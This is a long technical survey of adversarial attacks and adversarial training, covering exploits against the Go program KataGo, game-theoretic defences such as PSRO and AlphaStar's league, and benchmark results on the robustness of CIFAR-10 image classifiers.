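More search tends to weaken an attack when the victim has to look only a few moves ahead to see the damage, as with the pass and gift attacks. It may have weakened the atari adversary for the same reason, since in that adversary's sample game the victim made its last mistake one move before the capture. The stall adversary weakened just as quickly, but the reason is less obvious.

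The original cyclic attack, the big adversary's attack and the final attack from the nine rounds of adversarial training all kept working at far higher search budgets. In a cyclic attack, the moves that make the ring's capture unavoidable can come long before the capture itself. If the search has to consider $b$ replies at each turn, looking $d$ moves ahead takes roughly $b^d$ visits. With $b = 5$, looking two moves further ahead would take 25 times as many visits.

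Wang and colleagues measured how much deeper their adversary's traps became after it had trained against more search. They compared 25 games that an earlier version of the adversary won against a victim using 1,600 visits with 25 games that the finished adversary won against a victim using ten million visits. The average distance between the last chance to save the ring and the fastest possible capture rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4.

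A victim's win rate against a fixed adversary can misrepresent how much search helps. A program that searches more might form fewer rings without judging them any better. The adversary also models its victim as playing without search, so its predictions get worse as the victim searches more. To avoid these problems, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, went back to its last chance to win in each, and let it search longer on that move. It found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

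Those positions came from the earlier adversary, which had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits. The finished adversary's traps were much harder to escape. The researchers chose five positions from games in which it had beaten KataGo at one million visits, and gave KataGo one billion visits to find the right move. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. The researchers estimate that one billion visits is about a hundred times the search used in typical matches between computers.

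An attacker could also make better use of search. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at one million visits, and in five of those losses it had reached a winning position before making a mistake. Wang and colleagues went back to these five positions and had the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search when predicting its replies. Simulating 100 visits corrected three of the mistakes and required about 60,000 extra visits per move, far fewer than KataGo was using. Simulating 100,000 visits corrected all five. Winning those five games would have raised the adversary's win rate from 82% to 92%.

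## Experiments with other game-playing agents and with many training opponents

In the Go experiments, defended networks beat the attacks they had trained on but lost to new ones. Simulated robots had shown the same pattern several years earlier, so it isn't limited to Go programs. Researchers have also tried training against many opponents at once, or aiming for an equilibrium strategy that no opponent can exploit. Some of the resulting players are harder to exploit, but most of those tested against a retrained attacker play much simpler games than Go.

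### Simulated robots

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) introduced the kind of attack that later beat KataGo. The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play to compete one-on-one. In one game, a runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. In another, two robots wrestle, and a robot wins by staying on its feet after the other falls.

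The researchers froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million simulation steps, less than 3% of the victim's own training. The adversary had only black-box access. In the running game, it played the blocker and learned never to stand up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched. This adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

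To find out why, the researchers fed the runner a fixed, false observation that showed the blocker at its starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, although it did worse than before against the normal blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so an unfamiliar opponent alone wasn't enough to make the runner fall.

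The attack was less reliable in wrestling. A wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did much worse when the wrestlers had simple four-legged bodies, perhaps because it had fewer joint positions to confuse the victim with.

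Gleave and colleagues tested adversarial training in the running game. They retrained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10%. But a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. A second runner, trained against both opponents in random order, kept most of its ordinary skill, though the normal blocker's win rate rose from a little under half to 57%.

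The researchers then trained new adversaries against both retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, and they also beat the original runner. However, they won in a different way, by lying down where the runner would trip over them. In Go, nearly every new adversary went back to capturing rings, whereas here retraining seems to have removed the first weakness and forced the attacker to find another. The researchers took this as a reason to try the defence on a larger scale. They ran only one round of it, in one game, and the victims have no rating against people, who would be unlikely to fall over at the sight of somebody lying on the ground.

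### How training can go in circles

Retraining against only the newest adversary can leave an agent exploitable even if it learns to beat that adversary in every round. In rock-paper-scissors, such a learner keeps moving from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the learner scores 1 against its latest opponent in every round, but its exploitability also stays at 1 because another choice always beats it.

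The double oracle method avoids this by keeping every strategy found so far. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) credits it to McMahan and colleagues, who published it in 2003. Each round solves a restricted game in which both players may use only the strategies on the list. An "oracle", a procedure that finds best responses, then searches the full game for the best reply to that solution and adds it to the list. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, the rounds go as follows:

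1. The list contains only rock, so both players play rock. The best response in the full game is paper, which earns 1. Paper joins the list.
2. The list contains rock and paper. Paper earns 1 against rock and 0 against paper, while rock earns 0 and −1, so both players choose paper. The best response is scissors, which earns 1 and joins the list.
3. The list contains all three choices, so the players look for the best mixture.

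Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. The opponent's expected payoffs are

$$\text{rock: } s-p,\qquad \text{paper: } r-s,\qquad \text{scissors: } p-r$$

These add up to zero. Unless all three are zero, at least one is positive, and the opponent can profit by always playing the move that earns it. A safe mixture must therefore have $r=p=s$, which gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. The best response now earns 0, so the oracle adds no new strategy and the method stops.

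In the first two rounds, the double oracle behaves just like the learner that trains only against its latest opponent. They differ in the third, when that learner returns to rock because rock beats scissors. The double oracle still has paper on its list, and paper would beat rock.

Another method, fictitious play, trains against an equal mixture of all past strategies. If the past strategies are rock and paper, paper earns ½ on average, scissors 0 and rock −½. The learner therefore picks paper again and takes longer to discover scissors, but the mixture approaches the equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The nine-round Go experiment was closer to fictitious play than to training on the latest adversary alone, because the victim kept its games against every earlier adversary.

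The double oracle is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a finite two-player game if the oracle finds exact best responses, but it may have to list every strategy first, as it did here. Go has too many strategies to list, so large games need a version that uses approximate responses and a short list of strategies.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built such a version, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The list consists of complete ways of playing, most of them neural networks, and training takes the place of the exact oracle. The method repeats four steps:

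1. Play the listed policies against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Use the table to calculate a mixture of policies for each player.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn at random from the other player's mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the list.

The second step can use any rule for choosing the mixture. Equal weights give fictitious play, and weights taken from an equilibrium of the table give the double oracle algorithm.

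An equilibrium mixture may give no weight to a weak policy, as it gave none to rock in the second round above. A new policy trained against that mixture then gets no practice in the parts of the game that only weak players reach, which matters for attacks like those on KataGo. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guaranteed every listed policy a minimum share of the training games. In their poker tests, exploitability was lowest when they reserved 40% of the probability for these minimum shares and split it evenly among the policies.

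The researchers measured exploitability exactly in Leduc poker, a toy game with a six-card deck. PSRO and a faster parallel version of it reduced exploitability more quickly at first than a neural-network form of fictitious play, but both then levelled off, and fictitious play ended with the lower exploitability. They think fictitious play learned better mixtures of moves late in a hand, whereas PSRO picks one complete policy from its mixture before play begins. PSRO won more against fixed, weaker programs, but a best response could still exploit it even in this small game.

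Another of their experiments shows how closely agents can adapt to the partner they train with. Pairs of agents learned laser tag, a game of shooting light beams in a small maze, and the researchers then swapped partners between separate training runs. After the swap, the two players' combined score fell by 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the largest. With the parallel version of PSRO, the drops were 5.5% and 15%. The new partners had not trained to exploit anyone, so this test is much milder than an adversarial attack.

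Each new policy requires a full training run, so PSRO takes a lot of computation in complicated games. Researchers are still working on this problem, for example in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

### Many opponents at once

PSRO adds opponents one after another. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tried a simpler method that trains a victim alongside a fixed number of opponents from the start. The opponents differ only in their random starting weights. Training alternates between improving the opponents against the victim and improving the victim against all of them. With $n$ opponents, the method takes $n+1$ times as much computation as self-play with the same number of steps for the victim.

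The experiments with many training opponents used two small games with no human standard of play. After each victim had finished training, new adversaries were trained to beat it. In laser tag, the self-play victims trained for 25 million steps, and an adversary needed fewer than 15 million on average to start beating them. Against victims that had trained with 80 opponents, adversaries needed almost twice as long. Adding more opponents helped less as the population grew.

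The defence therefore used 81 times as much computation to make the attack take somewhat less than twice as many training steps. The attack still needed fewer than 30 million steps, while the victim and its opponents had used about 2,025 million between them. The attacker's training fell from roughly 60% of the defender's to 1.5%. Czempin and Gleave argue that the defence can still be worthwhile if the defender has computation to spare or can limit how often an attacker plays against the victim.

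Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the defended laser-tag victims on average. Against the self-play victims, the adversaries' average results got worse after about 20 million steps, and some of these victims were hard to exploit. Population training thus made the victims more alike and delayed the first successful attack, but it did not make them safer against an attacker that trained for long enough.

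The defence worked better in the second game, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other must infer it from the first player's movements. At first the researchers couldn't find any successful attack. They then let the players send each other meaningless signals, which a perfect player would ignore, and adversaries learned to confuse their victims when there were at least 50 possible signals. Training with only two opponents removed most of this weakness, and using 16 was no better. An adversary had to train for at least as long as the victim to gain any advantage, and even with twice as much training its advantage was small.

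Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game has, and the second game had only a handful. If that is right, Go would need a large and varied population of opponents. Their opponents differed only by chance at the start, and they propose deliberately training future opponents to be as different from one another as possible.

### AlphaStar's league

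The largest experiment of this kind produced AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build up an economy and fight battles in real time. According to the company's announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), it was the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how it trained in a league of three kinds of agent:

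- Main agents are the ones meant for use. They play against themselves and against past members of the league, and they meet the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
- Main exploiters play only against the current main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- League exploiters play against all past members and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

Each agent started by imitating human games. The trainers periodically reset the exploiters to that starting point so that they would find new strategies instead of refining old ones. Even if an exploiter could win only with a trick that any good player would refute, the main agents still had to learn to beat it. This method is close to iterated adversarial training, except that the attackers and the main agents train at the same time. The full league trained 12 agents at once and created almost 900 players in 44 days.

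Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the exploiters contributed in a smaller league with one map and one match-up. They gave each whole league a score related to exploitability, where higher is better. The score was 6% with main agents only, 35% with main exploiters added, and 62% with league exploiters added as well. They also recorded an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. This was 46% with plain self-play and about 70% when the opponents included past versions, so self-play alone led to more forgetting.

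AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players, which makes it an expert but not clearly superhuman. It earned this rank under anonymous accounts, against opponents chosen by the game's matchmaking system. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how well it would resist exploitation by someone who played it repeatedly. Inside the league, the exploiters became less successful over time, which could mean that the main agents had few weaknesses left or that the exploiters were poor at finding them. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, somewhat supports the second explanation. Its exploiters, each trained towards a specified goal, were much better at finding weaknesses than exploiters of AlphaStar's type.

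### Seeking an equilibrium directly

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, took another route with their program DeepNash. Stratego is a board game in which each player has 40 pieces and cannot see the types of the opponent's pieces. DeepNash learns by self-play, without exploiters, but with a changed reward that is meant to stop it from circling. If $r_i$ is player $i$'s ordinary reward, the changed reward is

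$$r_i' = r_i-\eta\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)}+\eta\log\frac{\pi_j(a_j)}{\rho_j(a_j)}$$

Here $\pi_i(a_i)$ is the probability that the player chooses action $a_i$, and $\rho_i(a_i)$ is its probability under a fixed reference strategy. The opponent is $j$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference strategy does, and gains reward when the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, this penalises a player for switching entirely from rock to paper.

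With the reference held fixed, learning settles at a single point. That point isn't yet an equilibrium of the real game, so it becomes the new reference and the process repeats. In an idealised setting, the sequence of these points provably converges to a Nash equilibrium. DeepNash only approximates this process, using a neural network and a limited number of training steps. The network also gives every move some probability, including obvious mistakes, so the researchers added steps that remove very unlikely moves.

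DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games (84%) against people on Gravon, an online games platform, and reached third place in its rankings. This is expert play, but DeepNash, like AlphaStar, earned its ranking against ordinary opponents. A high win rate doesn't establish how close DeepNash comes to an exact equilibrium.

A more direct approach is to measure exploitability during training and reduce it. *ApproxED* (2023) does this with networks that learn best responses, and it outperformed earlier methods in a range of games, including small ones such as rock-paper-scissors. Perolat and colleagues considered this unworkable in Stratego because estimating a best response there takes too much computation to repeat throughout training.

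### Estimating exploitability, and what a failed attack means

Researchers can estimate a trained agent's exploitability by freezing it and training one opponent against it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) developed a general method for this in *Approximate Exploitability*. It closely resembles the victim-play that Wang and colleagues later used on KataGo, and its estimates are also only lower bounds.

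Timbers and colleagues checked how far these estimates fall short of the true value in a simplified version of two-player Texas hold'em, using three crude strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. For comparison, they ran local best response, an older method that uses hand-written poker knowledge. The figures below are in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per game and add up an opponent's gains from both seats.

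| Strategy under attack | True value | Trained opponent | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The trained opponent found only 69% of the weakness in a player that always calls, which is a very simple strategy. The older method found almost all of it because it assumes that the player will call, but it missed about a third of the weakness in random play. Either method alone would have made one of these strategies look considerably safer than it was.

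The researchers also attacked chess and Go programs that they had trained in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. In chess, they could exploit the program after 50,000 batches of training data, but not after 100,000 or more. They don't conclude that the later versions were safe, because their adversary started from random weights and never won a game against them, so it had no successes to learn from. Wang and colleagues overcame the same difficulty in Go by first training their adversary against weaker networks. The chess program was also not very strong, since even with search it could beat the standard program Stockfish only up to level 5.

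In Go, the adversary learned to win no matter how much the program searched, but it took longer to learn when the program searched more. It exploited the scoring at the end of the game, much as the pass attack on KataGo did two years later.

Ordinary matches can also hide a weakness. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues played a near-equilibrium strategy against an agent they knew was highly exploitable. The strategy won only 30% of what a best response would have won, because an equilibrium strategy limits its own worst-case losses rather than targeting its opponent's errors. Wins over strong players, like those of AlphaStar and DeepNash, may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent would fare against a dedicated attacker.

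### Retrained defences and retrained attackers

Weak attackers and defences that don't generalise remain problems in more recent work. *Keep on Going* (2025), on motion training for humanoid robots, argues that an attacker rewarded only for the defender's losses may stop improving, after which the defender overfits to a weak opponent. Something similar probably happened in the later rounds of the Go experiment. To keep the attacker improving, *Keep on Going* rewards it separately for making the robot fall. A survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists generalisation and computing requirements among the field's open problems.

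Guo and colleagues (2023) designed PATROL, a defence for two-player zero-sum games. It treats adversarial training as a game in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds, and it aims to balance resisting attacks with doing the ordinary task well. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested PATROL against bystander adversaries, which take no part in the victim's task and influence the victim only through their shared surroundings. They used a driving simulator and small StarCraft II battles, which are far simpler than the full game that AlphaStar plays, and did not compare the victims with people.

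Peng and colleagues first tried plain retraining against three fixed adversaries in one of the battles. The victims' win rate under attack rose from zero to 80%, but their win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. The defended Go networks lost much less of their ordinary skill. The retraining had not stabilised when it ended.

PATROL did better in a simpler battle, where its victims won 82% of games under attack and 98% without one. After Peng and colleagues retrained the adversaries against these victims, the win rate under attack fell to 38%, while ordinary play was unaffected. However, they also changed the number of adversaries, so the drop may not be due to retraining alone. The bystander attack is also outside the two-player setting for which Guo and colleagues designed PATROL. The result is a reason not to rely on PATROL beyond that setting, but it does not show how well the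 defence works within it.

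## Benchmarks: what adversarial training has achieved in image classifiers

Researchers have measured adversarial training for longest in image classification, using much the same test since 2017. The test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. An attacker may alter each picture slightly, and a network's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it still labels correctly. Its clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly when the pictures are unaltered. An ordinary network has a robust accuracy of zero. The best robust accuracy has risen from about 44% to nearly 74%, but the training protects mostly against the kind of change the network trained on.

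### Training on the most damaging change

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The standard threat model lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, a limit usually written as 8/255. This $\ell_\infty$ limit restricts the largest single change, not the total.

Such small changes can do a lot of damage because thousands of tiny effects add up. Suppose that raising any one number by 1 shifts the network's score for the correct class by 0.0005, up for some numbers and down for others. If someone moves every number by 8 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.2. An attacker who picks the harmful direction for each number lowers the score by about 12.

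With white-box access, the attacker can compute these directions from the network's gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each number. In a real network the directions change as the picture changes, so a good attack takes several small steps. The standard training method, from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, uses an attack of this kind called projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step is

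$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\alpha$ is the step size. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest end of that range.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point within the limit. Take a colour value of 120, which the attacker may move anywhere between 112 and 128. The first steps might go as follows:

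1. The random start puts the value at 125.
2. The gradient for this value is 0.003, so raising it would increase the loss. The attack adds 2 and gets 127. It would have done the same if the gradient had been 0.3.
3. The gradient is still positive. Adding 2 gives 129, which is out of range, so the attack sets the value to 128.
4. The rest of the picture has changed too, and the gradient is now −0.001. The attack subtracts 2 and gets 126.

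The attack also changes the other 3,071 numbers at the same time. After the seventh step, training adjusts the network's weights to label the altered picture correctly. When the same picture comes up again, the attack starts from a new random point, against a network that has since changed.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD finds changes close to the worst possible by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but the losses were all very similar. They conjecture that an attacker who relies on gradients won't find changes that produce a much higher loss, although they can't rule out a rare exception.

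Training against a weaker attack can be useless. An older attack takes a single large step, and networks trained against it at the standard limit learned to handle that step but had no resistance to PGD. Mądry and colleagues also found that adversarial training only works if the network has enough capacity. When they trained very small networks against PGD, some gave every picture the same label.

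"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a large, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and 45.8% under twenty.

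### The record since 2018

These figures show how much a robustness score depends on the attack. To make results comparable, the public leaderboard RobustBench tests every network with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and one method that uses no gradients. A picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each network, since an attack designed for a particular defence may fool the network more often than AutoAttack does.

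In early April 2026, the top entry on the CIFAR-10 table was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table below shows how the record developed, using the lowest robust accuracy demonstrated for each network.

| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/a | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
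| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | A loss that balances clean and robust accuracy | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled pictures | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network and extra pictures | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by more than 20 points between 2018 and 2020 and by about 8 points over the next four years. The later gains came largely from training on synthetic images, which image generators can produce in almost any quantity. Accuracy on unaltered images rose along with robust accuracy.

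The record has not changed since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still lists the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on RobustBench. Accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leading network in April 2026 had a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%, according to RobustBench.

### What more data and compute can buy

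Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the problem remained unsolved simply because nobody had used enough data and compute. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfectly realistic pictures, one of these reduces to

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

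where $L$ is the loss under attack, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but $E$ remains however large they become.

The formula also gives the best way to divide compute between network size and training data. With a hundred times as much compute, a developer should make the network about 9 times larger and use about 11 times as many images. Earlier record holders used networks that were too large for their data. With the same training compute as the 2023 leader, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with a network less than a third of its size. Their record network used more compute, over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

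Further scaling looks much less promising. The researchers predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and compute. They estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which is several hundred million times the compute used for the record and would take 25,000 high-end graphics processors roughly 3,000 years.

This prediction extrapolates very far from a few hundred training runs, all with one family of networks. A second formula fitted the data about as well and gave a somewhat higher value of $E$, so the ceiling could be lower than 90%. The prediction also assumes the existing training method. A better algorithm or network design might need far less compute, and Bartoldson and colleagues see this as the way forward.

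### What people see in the altered pictures

To find out why there might be a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the altered versions. The three people did about 25% worse on average than on the originals. If they had labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

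Some of the attacks had changed what the picture appeared to show. The researchers classed a picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. In others, they could not make out any clear object. A network that labelled these pictures as people do would still lose points on the benchmark.

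After removing the invalid pictures, Bartoldson and colleagues put the network's robust accuracy at 79.49% and people's average at 96.46%. The gap is still about 17 points. Invalid pictures may explain why nobody could score 100%, but they don't explain why networks do worse than people.

The comparison is rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and the estimate assumes they would have made no mistakes on the other 7,371 pictures. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and a similar attack designed to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further, so 90.46% doesn't measure worst-case human performance.

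### Attacks of a kind the network has not seen

A network with high robust accuracy has learned to resist one kind of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested attackers who could choose between two kinds. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255, half the usual limit, and it reached a robust accuracy of 71.0%. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could also use $\ell_1$ changes, which are limited in total size but can alter a few pixels greatly. It fell to 8.7% when the attacker could instead choose between small $\ell_\infty$ changes and a slight rotation and shift of the picture.

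A simplified example shows how resisting one kind of change can conflict with resisting another. Suppose each input has one strong clue, which is usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other. It also has 10,000 weak clues, which are very noisy but average +0.02 for the first class and −0.02 for the second. Either the strong clue or the sum of the weak ones, which averages +200 or −200, is usually enough to identify the class.

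An attacker who may change every number by 0.04 can make the weak clues look like those of the other class but hardly affects the strong clue, so a classifier that relies on the strong clue resists this attack. An attacker who may make a total change of 2 can flip the strong clue but shifts the sum of the weak ones by only 2, so resisting this attack means relying on the weak clues. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in this setting no classifier can do better than guessing when its errors are averaged over the two attacks.

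The trade-off between defending against different attacks is less extreme for real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on the worse of an $\ell_\infty$ and an $\ell_1$ change for each picture, and it classified 61.1% of pictures correctly against an attacker who could use either. The most they could have expected was 66.2%, the lower score of two networks that were each trained and tested on one of the attacks. A network trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes and rotations reached 65.7%, but this fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with a smaller $\ell_\infty$ change. The computation needed for this training also rises in proportion to the number of kinds of attack it includes.

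Developers can't train against an attack that nobody has thought of yet. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests networks on six attacks that were kept out of their training. Four of the attacks were new, including one that adds simulated fog and one that adds snowflakes, both in the pattern the attacker finds most damaging. The images came from a hundred classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. A network's score against an attack is its total accuracy at six attack strengths, as a percentage of the best results from networks trained on that same attack.

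| $\ell_\infty$ limit in training | Clean accuracy | Score on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Average score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Even the strongest adversarial training more than doubled an ordinary network's score against unseen attacks. But beyond a limit of 8, stronger training lowered that score, while the score against the familiar attack remained high. Kang and colleagues got better results by training on $\ell_2$ changes, whose combined size is limited. The best of those networks scored 50.7 against the unseen attacks.

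The CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses only one kind of change at one size, so it can't show such differences. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents an automated test suite that applies three kinds of limit on the change, each at several sizes, to ten networks from RobustBench.

### Overfitting to the training pictures

A network can become less robust if adversarial training goes on too long, even against the attack it trains on. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used the method of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on new pictures throughout training. Accuracy reached 56.8% soon after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the network kept getting better at resisting attacks on its training pictures.

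This differs from the failure of one-step training, in which the network learned to resist a particular attack but remained open to a stronger one. The networks that Rice and colleagues studied had fitted their training pictures too closely, so their resistance to the same PGD attack carried over less and less to pictures they had not seen. The same decline occurred on three other image collections and with other training methods. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also shows it in a smaller network.

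The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from when its robustness peaked. With this alone, the original method had a robust error rate of 43.2%, matching the 43.4% of a newer method that had seemed a large advance. So some of the apparent progress after 2018 had come from stopping at the right time. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training pictures, but none clearly beat early stopping. Adding unlabelled pictures sometimes did, though the results varied widely from one stage of training to the next.

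Synthetic pictures may have helped so much partly because they give networks less opportunity to memorise their training data. In the runs that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their formulas, the networks saw nearly every picture only once. The benefit of synthetic pictures also fits with proofs that robust classification can require more data than ordinary classification.

### The price in clean accuracy

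Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, where every network had the same design, this accuracy fell from 86.7% without adversarial training to 70.8% with the strongest version. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, it fell by about 8 percentage points. Theorists have proved that some loss is unavoidable in certain simple models, but their proofs don't establish how much accuracy real image classifiers must lose.

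Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean images. The top robust model on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, about 6 points below the best ordinary classifiers, which get nearly every picture right. It is only about one point below the ordinary network in the same table, but that network is smaller and had no extra data, whereas the top model trained on 300 million synthetic pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and still finds a substantial loss of accuracy.

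Some developers recover the lost accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. RobustBench lists two such systems with clean accuracies of about 95.2%, slightly above the ordinary network in its table. Their robust accuracies are 69.71% and 68.06%, a few points below the leader's. More recent methods also involve a trade-off. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of about 5 points in one measure of robust accuracy for a small network, and a modest loss of clean accuracy.

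### Defences that only blocked the test

Most published alternatives to adversarial training have done much worse when other researchers attacked them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by the machine-learning conference ICLR, all of which claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker, whether or not their designers intended this. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat models the designers had chosen.

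Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10 before passing the picture to the network. A very small change usually doesn't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the network is as fragile as before, and a change of 8 is often enough to alter the rounded value. The attacker can calculate the gradient at the rounded picture and apply it as if there were no rounding. This gradient is approximate, but it usually points in a harmful direction, and many small steps make up for the error. Athalye and colleagues developed a general version of this technique. Against defences that alter the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

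Several checks can suggest that a defence is only hiding its gradients. A one-step attack should not do better than an attack with many steps, and an attacker without access to the network should not do better than one with full access. An attacker who may change the picture without limit should always succeed, since he could replace it with a different one. If any of these checks fails, the attack used in the test is probably at fault, and the network may be much weaker than it looks.

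The method of Mądry and colleagues passed these checks. Athalye and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 47%, close to the figure in the original paper, while five of the seven defences with hidden gradients fell to 5% or less. The other defence that did not hide its gradients, a variant of adversarial training that used one-step attacks in its final stage, scored only 15%, with perturbations limited to half the usual size.

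In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences that their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and found ways around all thirteen. Designers may therefore not be the best people to attack their own defences.

AutoAttack has made exaggerated claims easier to detect, but it can still miss weaknesses. One defence on RobustBench damps small variations in the activations of a network that has already had adversarial training. Adding it to the leading network raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have been a record, but an attack adapted to the defence lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original. Adding it to another leading network raised the score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%. An adapted attack also lowered the score of a different defence, which used an unusual type of network layer, from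 71.28% to 64.20%.

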